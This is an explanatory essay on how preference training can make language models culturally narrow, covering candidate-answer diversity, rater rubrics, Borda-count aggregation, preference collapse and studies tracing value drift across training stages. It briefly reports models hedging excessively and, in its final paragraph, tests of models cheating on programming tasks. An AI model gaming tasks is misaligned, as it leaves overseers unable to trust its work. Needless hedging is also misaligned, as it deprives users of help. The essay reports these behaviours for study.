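Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by using negatively-correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The simplest way to do this is to have one model write all four answers together, using the prompt "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model then writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

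For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent answers from GPT-4o all opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. A rater could choose between them only on details of phrasing. When GPT-4o wrote four answers together, one said that life isn't all about productivity and that conversation has value in itself. Another suggested spending five minutes on the task first, since chatting might be one more way to put it off. A rater who chooses between those two shows something about their values.

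On average across the models, this method raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. The models could evidently express these values but rarely did so unprompted. There is a risk that a model told to be diverse will produce its stereotype of a traditional person. Some answers began by announcing a point of view. When the researchers later collected data on a large scale, they told the model to leave out such openings.

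They also tested whether the choice of candidates affects what a model can learn. They took about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM and assembled three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from one Llama model, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and answers that one Llama model wrote together. A GPT-4o judge played a rater with a fixed taste and always chose, say, the most traditional answer available. The researchers trained models on these choices and measured how often the same judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. A result of 50% means that training achieved nothing. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, the results were:

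| Taste of the simulated rater | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Answers written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

A rater with perfectly consistent traditional values could hardly influence the model through ordinary candidates, and drawing them from 21 models instead of one helped only a little. The pattern held for most of the other training methods and for a larger model, but some gains were small. With one reinforcement-learning method, the larger model's result for secular-rational values rose only from about 50% to 55%. The experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent preference from varied candidates, but because the same judge chose the answers and marked the results, it doesn't show that the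 judge's idea of traditional values matches anyone's in Brazil or India. Zhang and colleagues consider the failure of ordinary sampling better established than the success of their alternative, which they tested only on these two dimensions.

The failure occurs partly because the optimal solution depends on the reference model. Suppose all four candidate replies to the man whose mother has just died are secular. Raters' choices can then show whether they prefer longer or warmer replies, but not whether they would prefer one that mentions prayer. The reward model has no direct evidence on whether a religious reply would be better, so the trained model remains about as likely to give one as the reference model was.

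A narrow set of candidate answers therefore mostly preserves a leaning that a model already has and need not create one. All 21 models were finished chat models, so the study does not show which stage of training gave them their leaning. Two steps in the argument are also in tension, because if the candidate answers all express the same values, the raters' own values can have little effect. Recruiting raters from more countries won't help until the answers vary too.

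Meta has released a dataset, Community Alignment, that varies both the raters and the answers. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three answers that a Llama model had written together and one ordinary answer. In later turns, all four were written together. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree about the same answers.

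### Rules that raters follow

Another objection is that raters may not be expressing their own taste. Kirk and colleagues gave their participants no guidelines, and Meta told its raters "Personal Opinion Only", but such freedom is unusual. Zhang and colleagues note that people who produce "preference" data often apply somebody else's rubric. If commercial raters do so, their nationality matters less than either study suggests, and the cultural judgments come from whoever wrote the rubric.

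A good rule can make a model less parochial than its raters, as OpenAI's instructions to the contractors who evaluated the finished InstructGPT models illustrate. OpenAI defined a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless, and said which of these should usually take priority when they conflict. It told contractors that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" is not necessarily the American one. It also told them to mark down answers that assumed facts the user hadn't given. A contractor following that last rule would penalise a reply to the dinner question that assumed the host drinks, even if the contractor always brings wine.

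Rules can also reflect a particular culture. The same contractors had to flag any answer that contained sexual content, expressed a moral judgment or denigrated a "protected class", a term from American discrimination law. OpenAI also suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because the instructions told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. If so, users everywhere encountered a habit that came partly from OpenAI's instructions, regardless of the manners of the Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors who applied them.

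If the objection is right, the narrowness comes from the developer's staff, who write the rules, rather than from the raters, unless the developer asks the public to help write them. This is true whether people or an AI judge apply the rules. Narrow rules may be easier to correct than a narrow pool of raters, since rewriting a document is cheaper than recruiting raters in fifty countries. But outsiders can't judge the rules when a company keeps its rater instructions private.

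Rules also don't settle every comparison. Even with shared instructions, two InstructGPT contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told contractors to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them. If one of the answers offers a grieving stranger a prayer, contractors following that instruction will draw on their own upbringing to judge it.

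## What one reward score does to disagreement between cultures

When raters from different cultures disagree about how to console a grieving stranger, the developer still has to give each reply one score. The argument's next premise is that this score discards the disagreement and that optimisation then enlarges the majority's lead. The premise follows from the arithmetic of preference training if raters choose between only two answers. With three or more, the majority's favourite doesn't always win, and the outcome can depend on an answer that no rater wanted.

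### Two groups and two answers

Suppose group A makes up 70% of the raters and picks answer 1 in 90% of comparisons with answer 2. Group B makes up the other 30% and picks answer 1 in only 10%. The reward model learns from the pooled choices, in which answer 1 wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) derives the same kind of weighted average for any number of groups. The reward gap that fits a 66% share is ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66, which is the same gap that a single group with a 66% preference for answer 1 would produce.

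If the reference model finds the two answers equally likely, the optimal model with β = 1 gives answer 1 in 66% of cases. With β = 0.1, the raters' odds of about 1.9 to one become 760 to one, and the model gives answer 1 in 99.9% of cases. If users divide into groups in the same proportions as raters, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 increases the share of users who get the answer they prefer from 55% to 66%, so a developer who tracked only average satisfaction would see an improvement. But while the share rises from 63% to 90% in group A, it falls from 37% to 10% in group B.

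The obvious remedy is to recruit the groups more evenly. Still assuming equal reference probabilities, answer 1 would then appear this often:

| Raters | Pooled share for answer 1 | Answer 1 at β = 1 | Answer 1 at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 66% | 66% | 99.9% |
| 55% A, 45% B | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a small β, even a slight imbalance in recruitment has a large effect. When the groups are exactly equal, the reward gap is zero, so the tuned model keeps the reference model's default whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives answer 1 nine times out of ten, so will the tuned model. Balanced recruitment therefore produces balanced answers only if the reference model was already balanced. With β = 1, cancelling the nine-to-one default would require a panel drawn entirely from group B. A large β limits how much a majority of raters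 can outweigh a minority, but it also keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model's default.

Groups A and B disagree much more sharply than the national samples did in the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. But mild preferences have a similar effect. If group A picks answer 1 in 60% of comparisons and group B in 50%, the pooled share is 57%, and with β = 0.1 the model gives answer 1 in 94% of cases. Many people in both groups prefer answer 2 but rarely get it.

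### Preference collapse

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that training with a small β exaggerates any uneven split between two answers. They give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, if 80% of raters prefer one of the two answers, the model chooses it 99.9999% of the time. The proof assumes that the reward model fits the split exactly and that training reaches the optimum.

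Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". They point out that without a penalty for departing from the reference model, a 51–49 split among raters is enough to make the optimal model give the majority's answer every time. The standard penalty reduces this effect but carries over the reference model's bias, so the tuned model is guaranteed to match the raters' split only if the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the reference model assigns both answers equal probability.

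To see how unevenly reference models assign probability, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies with two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, one reply was vastly more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. This is weak evidence about culture, partly because length may explain much of the imbalance, as Xiao and colleagues suspect. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long reply is usually far less probable than a short one. Comparing two particular texts also doesn't measure the combined probability of all the replies that mention prayer, which is what a religious user cares about.

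Xiao and colleagues also replaced the standard penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences. Used alone, this term ruined OPT-1.3B's writing. Perplexity, which is usually low for natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. They had to use the reference model again to define which replies counted as normal text. Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty in two, so that a developer can control variety separately from closeness to the reference model. In theory their method can reproduce the raters' split, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, but quality fell when they pushed variety too far, and a compromise setting worked best. The reference model that carries the cultural default also keeps the text readable, so a developer can't just remove its influence.

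### Three answers and the Borda count

When there are only two answers, a fitted score can match the pooled share exactly. With more answers, it can usually only approximate the pooled shares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that if several groups each follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own rewards, their pooled choices generally don't follow it for any single set of rewards.

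Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's religion or reading of the instructions. They proved that the learned rewards compromise between raters by ranking answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule that gives the same ranking. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers, and a reward function that can give each answer any value. Real reward models only approximate these conditions.

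*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that ranking answers by their fitted reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's reward can reduce the loss. This implies that each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda count. The two rankings therefore agree, because a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

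In the dinner question, this can overrule a majority. Suppose raters compare three pieces of advice: bring wine, bring sweets, or come empty-handed. Sixty per cent of them rank the options in that order. The other 40% come from places where many households don't drink, so they rank sweets first, empty-handed second and wine last. Wine wins 60% of comparisons against either alternative, for a Borda count of 60%. Sweets win 40% against wine but 100% against coming empty-handed, for a Borda count of 70%. The fitted reward for sweets is about 0.3 points higher than for wine. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal model recommends sweets about 21 times as often as wine.

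In this case the single score protects the minority by putting sweets first, because nearly everyone finds sweets acceptable. But this result depends on raters also seeing the empty-handed option, which nobody ranked first. Without it, wine wins 60–40, and with the same β the model recommends wine about 58 times as often as sweets. More generally, sweets lead only if more than a fifth of the sampled candidates tell the guest to come empty-handed. Shirali and colleagues give a numerical case in which raising a third answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

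Developers rarely control these proportions. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that adding copies can change the rewards of the other answers. Besides hiding some answers from raters, narrow sampling of candidates can therefore change which of the remaining answers gets the highest reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda counts also give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. For example, if the wine-lovers pretended to prefer arriving empty-handed to bringing sweets, wine would come first.

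A Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, which isn't always good. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of users: one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries win the Borda count, although long or short ones would give higher average satisfaction. When cultures differ over how to offer condolences, the same effect could produce a message too bland to comfort anyone.

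Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to the person choosing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose raters mostly come from well-off families. These raters mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. This spares most users a small annoyance but deprives a few of information they need to afford college. The learned ranking is guaranteed to match average benefit if hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every answer. Cultural differences are unlikely to work that way, since drinking customs affect opinions of wine far more than opinions of sweets. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover average benefit from anonymous comparisons. They warn that giving more weight to intense preferences would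 favour people with extreme views.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train only on the winner. This leads to the Copeland rule instead of a Borda count. The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Wine would win under that rule, and in the two-group example a 66–34 split would become 100–0 before optimisation began. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a theorem that RLHF also respects majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. How a developer collects and processes votes can therefore decide which culture's answer wins.

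### What the axioms show

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, offers a way to judge these rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of the 1950s. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. He proved that no such rule can simultaneously respect unanimous preferences, avoid letting one person dictate the result, and rank any two options using only people's views on those two. The Borda count fails the last condition, as the empty-handed guest shows. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cautions that the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, which fits continuous rewards to probabilities. Still, the theorem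 suggests that switching to another voting rule would replace one flaw with another.

A reward model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features and are fitted by minimising a convex loss, such as the Bradley–Terry loss. The proof assumes that each rater ranks all the answers by their own weighted sum of those features. Under the same assumptions, the fitted reward can also differ from the majority's ranking even when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking.

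Suppose a reward model can use only two features of an answer, its detail and its politeness. One group of raters values both equally, while the other dislikes detail and doesn't care about politeness. If most comparisons are between answers that differ greatly in detail, the best fit may reward detail and almost ignore politeness. Both groups would prefer an answer that is slightly less detailed but noticeably more polite than another, yet the model would give it the lower score.

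More flexible models don't necessarily solve this. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that both failures also occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and that the unanimity failure occurs with small neural networks with one hidden layer. They restored unanimity for weighted-sum rewards by assuming that the differences between the compared options are equal in size and spread evenly in every direction, which real data won't satisfy. The proofs show that these failures can happen, not that they are common, and real reward models are far larger than the networks studied. Because raters from many cultures are rarely unanimous, the unanimity failure matters more for an AI judge that applies a handful of written principles, which can easily all agree.

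In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how far average user satisfaction can fall below the best achievable. They assumed a single prompt, unlimited comparisons, and users who each choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number k. The larger k is, the more reliably people choose what they like better. If each user supplies one comparison, the best achievable average is, in the worst case, at least about k/2 times what any method delivers. Training a model to do at least as well as any rival in head-to-head comparisons matches this limit. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case ratio grows exponentially with k when the model must also stay close to its reference model. These are worst cases, so they don't show that users of existing chatbots lose this much.

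### Noise and real disagreement

Giving extra weight to the majority can also be desirable because, as Slocum and colleagues concede, it can remove errors. If 80% of raters recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a model that reproduces their split will answer wrongly a fifth of the time. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH, the dataset Slocum and colleagues trained on, and other researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random noise.

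Other datasets suggest that error accounts for the smaller part of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters were clearly split on 39% of pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause. Mistakes in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Differences over length played a part in 38% and 44%, and ambiguous prompts in about a fifth. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns length and layout, which may have little to do with culture.

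Reward models score two answers almost as far apart when raters disagree about which is better as when they agree. In HelpSteer2, where raters scored answers from 1 to 5, a model trained on combined ratings scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every rater's label separately didn't solve the problem.

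*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many ratings don't express a stable preference. People asked about unfamiliar or value-laden questions often make up an opinion on the spot. They may also agree about what they want but understand a word such as "helpful" differently, in which case the developer should fix the question instead of building a model for each group. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, so the noise evidently doesn't cancel out. But filtering can also skew the results, because a group might look inconsistent if, for example, its members were working in a second language.

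### When several answers are acceptable

Asking which answer is better forces people to disagree even if they would accept both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by asking Malaysians whether each answer was acceptable. Their example of the problem is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. A reward model that favours one date could teach a chatbot to leave out the other.

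The study had 20 participants from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous backgrounds. The researchers drew topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn them into prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three models each wrote one answer to every prompt. Three randomly assigned participants judged each answer separately and could accept all, some or none of them. After filtering, 107 prompts and 963 judgments remained.

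On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues use "hidden consensus" for those of these answers that a single-winner rule would drop. The three models had majority support on similar numbers of prompts (79, 80 and 73), but picking one winner per prompt made the first model look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14.

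The study's headline figure is that about 80% of prompts had two or more majority-supported answers. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced almost the same figure. The result therefore shows that participants accepted answers readily, but it doesn't show that the answers reflected different cultural perspectives. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, though the researchers present only a few examples. The win counts are also shaky, because 41% of prompts had no unique winner and the totals depend on how the researchers broke ties.

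The study also didn't train a reward model. A reward model could give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores instead of favoring one, and with β = 1 and a balanced reference model, the tuned model would use both. The study's useful lesson for data collection is that forced comparisons can't distinguish two answers that everyone accepts from two that divide the raters evenly, since both cases produce a score gap of zero.

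### One product, one policy

Even if a company needs a single policy for its chatbot and has to disappoint some users, that doesn't justify the policy that standard training produces. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy makes sense when the model can't tell what sort of user it is serving, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They argue that such a policy should maximise the average reward across users. Standard training doesn't do this, because it follows the Borda count, and anonymous comparisons don't contain the information needed to do it.

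A single policy can also adapt its answer to what users say about themselves, or give advice that covers more than one case. "Take wine if you know she drinks, and sweets if you don't" might beat all three original suggestions with both groups of raters. But training will favour this reply only if the judges reward it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that AI judges in standard evaluations penalised models for asking users to clarify an ambiguous request. If developers used the same judges for preference training, they could teach a model to guess a user's culture instead of asking.

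## Which stage of training makes a model culturally narrow

The argument's last premise is that preference training pushes a model further towards one culture than its earlier training did. Researchers test this by asking a model the same questions after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. Companies rarely release intermediate versions of their best models, so nearly all the evidence comes from small open models.

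On this evidence, supervised fine-tuning usually changes a model's leanings most, and preference training on standard data adds little. Preference training can still change a model's values sharply if the preferred and rejected answers express different values. Some leanings come from pretraining and remain after both later stages. These tests may also understate the effect of preference training, because much fine-tuning data comes from older chatbots that had already been through it.

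### Dialects, languages and opinions

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine open seven-billion-parameter models, all long obsolete: the pretrained Llama 2 and Mistral, and seven chat models or intermediate versions that developers had built from them. In one test, the researchers gave the models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word or name and the other guesses it. An American player, for example, hinted at Steve Jobs by describing a company whose symbol is a bitten fruit. The researchers cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked the model to supply it.

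The pretrained models guessed correctly about 5% (Llama 2) or 8% (Mistral) of the time, and their scores for American, Indian and Nigerian English were about a point apart. One developer's fine-tuning raised Mistral's score by 29 percentage points on American transcripts, 20 on Nigerian and 15 on Indian. By the end of training, the gap between dialects reached 17.1 points in one model. Preference training added little to this gap, although it raised one model's score on American English further.

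Speakers of all three dialects got better results after fine-tuning, so it widened a gap without making anyone worse off. The gap may already have existed, and fine-tuning may have exposed it by teaching the models to play the game. The pretrained models failed more than 90% of the time, which left little room for them to do worse for Indians than for Americans, so their similar scores don't show that they understood the dialects equally well. American English also doesn't always gain most. When the Chinese company 01.AI fine-tuned its Yi model without any preference training, accuracy rose by 7.4 points for Indian English, 4.0 for American and 2.4 for Nigerian.

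The content of the fine-tuning data seems to matter a great deal. Tülu 2, a chat model built on Llama 2, was meant to be an English assistant, but about 13% of its fine-tuning data turned out to be in other languages. After fine-tuning, it was better at finding answers in a passage in six of the nine languages that Ryan and colleagues tested. Zephyr, built on Mistral, was fine-tuned on data that was 99.9% English, and it became significantly worse at the same task in six of the nine. Both models got worse in Bengali, which had 71 examples in Tülu 2's data and none in Zephyr's.

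The models' opinions shifted too. On 245 survey questions, pretrained Llama 2 agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, by 2.5 points, while Llama 2 Chat agreed more with Americans, by 3.5 points. Americans' lead grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points over Jordanians and from 1.4 to 3.1 over Chinese respondents, but the model did not shift significantly toward Americans relative to Germans or Australians. The other models moved in the same direction. These shifts are small, and outsiders can't tell which stage of training produced them because Meta never released the fine-tuned version of Llama 2 Chat from before preference training.

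### How fine-tuning sets a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues trained their own models, which let them change one thing at a time. They started from pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. A "value drift" is a change in this mix of stances during training.

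Two popular fine-tuning datasets changed models' answers about immigration in quite different ways. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of everyday tasks, left that share almost unchanged but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

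The datasets themselves have the same leanings. On the contested topics, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. WildChat's neutrality came mostly from GPT-3.5 declining to answer. In a sample of 500 neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Both datasets were made to teach models to follow instructions, and a developer who chose between them for that purpose would also be choosing a stance on immigration.

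### When preference data changes values

Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the fine-tuned models, using two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH. The models' stances mostly stayed as they were after fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to the datasets' small value gap, the difference in values expressed by the preferred and rejected answers. The two answers in a pair usually take similar positions and differ in length, tone or style. This fits the evidence that raters seldom see candidate answers with different values.

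On UltraFeedback, however, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, more than Alpaca had shifted the smallest Llama model's stance on immigration. The researchers describe their result as "minimal to no value drift", which is too strong for climate change.

To test the effect of a wide gap in values between paired answers, researchers had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained on these pairs twice, first with the supportive answers as the preferred ones and then with the opposing answers. For the smallest Llama model, fine-tuned on WildChat, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in the first case and opposition by 46 points in the second. SimPO raised support by 15 points in the first case, and PPO barely changed the model's stance in either.

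They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the reference model. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO has the same penalty and, in theory, the same optimum. They also ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as for PPO and SimPO, so each training step could change the model much more. And PPO did shift models trained on Alpaca instead of WildChat. When the preferred answers opposed climate action, the models' opposition to it rose by 42 points. (The paper prints identical drifts for its Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, so one set of figures is presumably a mistake.) The experiment is good evidence that the value gap matters, but it doesn't establish how much the choice of algorithm matters.

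Work on a different trait also suggests that the content of the preference pairs is decisive. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training of OLMo, a family of open models with published intermediate versions. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this preference stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped during DPO. OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same stages but never acquired it. The Instruct model's preference pairs compared chat answers, while the Think model's pairs contrasted a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's.

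Stereotyping looks more like the stances on immigration, at least in one very small model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports scores for OLMo 2 1B on a test where 0.5 means no preference for stereotyped sentences over less stereotyped ones. The score changed little after supervised fine-tuning, going from 0.591 to 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after further reinforcement learning.

### What reward models inherit

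Developers build a reward model from a language model that already favors some values over others. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built from Google's Gemma and others from Meta's Llama. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

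Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based ones gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends". Even when one developer trained a reward model from each family on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The pretrained language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to such words, before any preference training.

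To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of some 77,000 comparisons, then stopped shrinking. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built from Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000, perhaps because its method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

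Pretraining can shape a finished model through both the reward and the reference model. A developer who recruited raters from every culture might still get reward scores that partly reflect the text in the pretraining data.

It is less clear how much this matters for culture. The main tests used one-word replies and sorted words by psychological category rather than by nation. Gemma and Llama also both come from American companies, so their makers' nationality can't explain the difference between them.

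A reward model's bias also doesn't always reach the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model behind Starling, a chat model built on Mistral. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it ranked the United States above every country except Morocco. Its ranking of the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll correlated with the American public's at 0.93.

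That correlation is weaker evidence of American taste than it seems, because people in many other places would also put Canada above North Korea. The full list also ranked Botswana and Senegal above the United Kingdom, and Kenya above Germany. The Starling language model did not pick up the reward model's ranking, and its own ranking stayed close to those of Mistral and the other models built on Mistral. The researchers suggest that questions about countries seldom came up during preference training. If so, the reward model would rarely have scored answers to such questions, and training would have had little effect on those answers.

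### Japan as the default example

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tests cultural bias by letting the model choose which country to talk about, whereas most tests compare a model's answers with a fixed set of correct or typical ones. Its dataset, CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), contains 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages. One question is what values shape family life "in region/place", with instructions to be brief and choose the place. A second model then identifies the countries in each reply.

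They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Between 43% and 78% of each model's replies were about a country where the language of the prompt is official. Among other countries, Japan was the one mentioned most often by five of the eight models. It tied with the United States in Gemini 2.5 Flash and trailed it in GPT-4o mini and Command R. The margin was sometimes large, as in Llama 4 Maverick, which mentioned Japan 2,701 times and the United States 1,074 times. Even for English prompts, the eight models together mentioned Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times to 2,028).

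Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight pretrained models with their chat versions, in English only. On average, the number of references to Japan rose from 148 to 341, and to the United States from 299 to 343. But the pretrained models failed to name a usable place on 243 questions, compared with 13 for the chat models. As a share of usable replies, references to the United States fell slightly, from 28% to 26%, while references to Japan rose from 14% to 26%. References to India and Russia also fell. Results varied widely between models, with references to the United States quadrupling in Mistral 7B but falling by a third in the largest Qwen model.

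The OLMo models show the stages separately. Out of 1,320 questions, the numbers of references were:

| Model | Country | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| OLMo-2-7B | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| OLMo-2-32B | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
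| OLMo-3-7B | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |

The largest jumps came with supervised fine-tuning, and later training mostly preserved them. The direction differed even within the OLMo family, where fine-tuning turned OLMo-2-7B towards the United States and OLMo-3-7B towards Japan. This suggests that the leaning depends on the dataset rather than on fine-tuning itself.

The pretrained models needed a different prompt, with worked examples, because they don't reliably follow instructions. The change of prompt probably affected the numbers, but chat versions of three OLMo models still tended to favour Japan and the United States when given the same prompt.

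The label "Western bias" fits the shift towards American survey answers, but not a model that uses Japan as its stock example of a culture. Choosing Japan is also weak evidence of the model's values or of how well it serves people in Japan, since it might describe Japanese family life as an American guidebook would. In another test, *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose among answers from 12 cultures with no information about the user. They picked British answers 18% of the time and American ones 17%, against 8% each if they had chosen evenly. A model could easily use Japan as its example and still assume a British or American user when it gives advice.

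### How the findings fit together

One study traces reward models' values to pretraining, while another concludes that post-training is decisive. These findings are compatible because a model can change a lot during fine-tuning and still differ from another model that had the same fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues gave two pretrained models the same later training and examined the differences that remained. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, like Bhatia and colleagues, followed one model through its stages of training and examined what changed.

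The relation between fine-tuning and preference training is clearest in a controlled experiment from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three pretrained models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Some models had only supervised fine-tuning, while others were then trained with DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's own answers.

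Every sequence exaggerated the imbalance in the data on questions that the training had covered. If 70% of the answers came from Democrats, the model sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning alone exaggerated the imbalance more than the sequences that ended in GRPO, so a majority's lead can grow without any comparisons between answers. The effect weakened when the models reasoned before answering, and the shift was smaller on questions that the training had not covered.

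Liu and colleagues also tried to correct a one-sided model. A second round of fine-tuning on evenly mixed data brought it back to the middle, but DPO on evenly mixed data left it close to where it had started, as expected from the arithmetic for evenly split raters. Correcting a strongly one-sided model with DPO required data with a clear majority from the other group. They did not test whether this holds for national cultures.

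All these models are tiny by commercial standards, and the best evidence about large ones concerns safety rather than culture. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that were pretrained and then fine-tuned on Gemini's own fine-tuning data, without the later stages of training. Their behaviour closely resembled that of the finished products on tests of refusing harmful requests, cheating on programming tasks and similar behaviour. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution against applying it to other companies' models.

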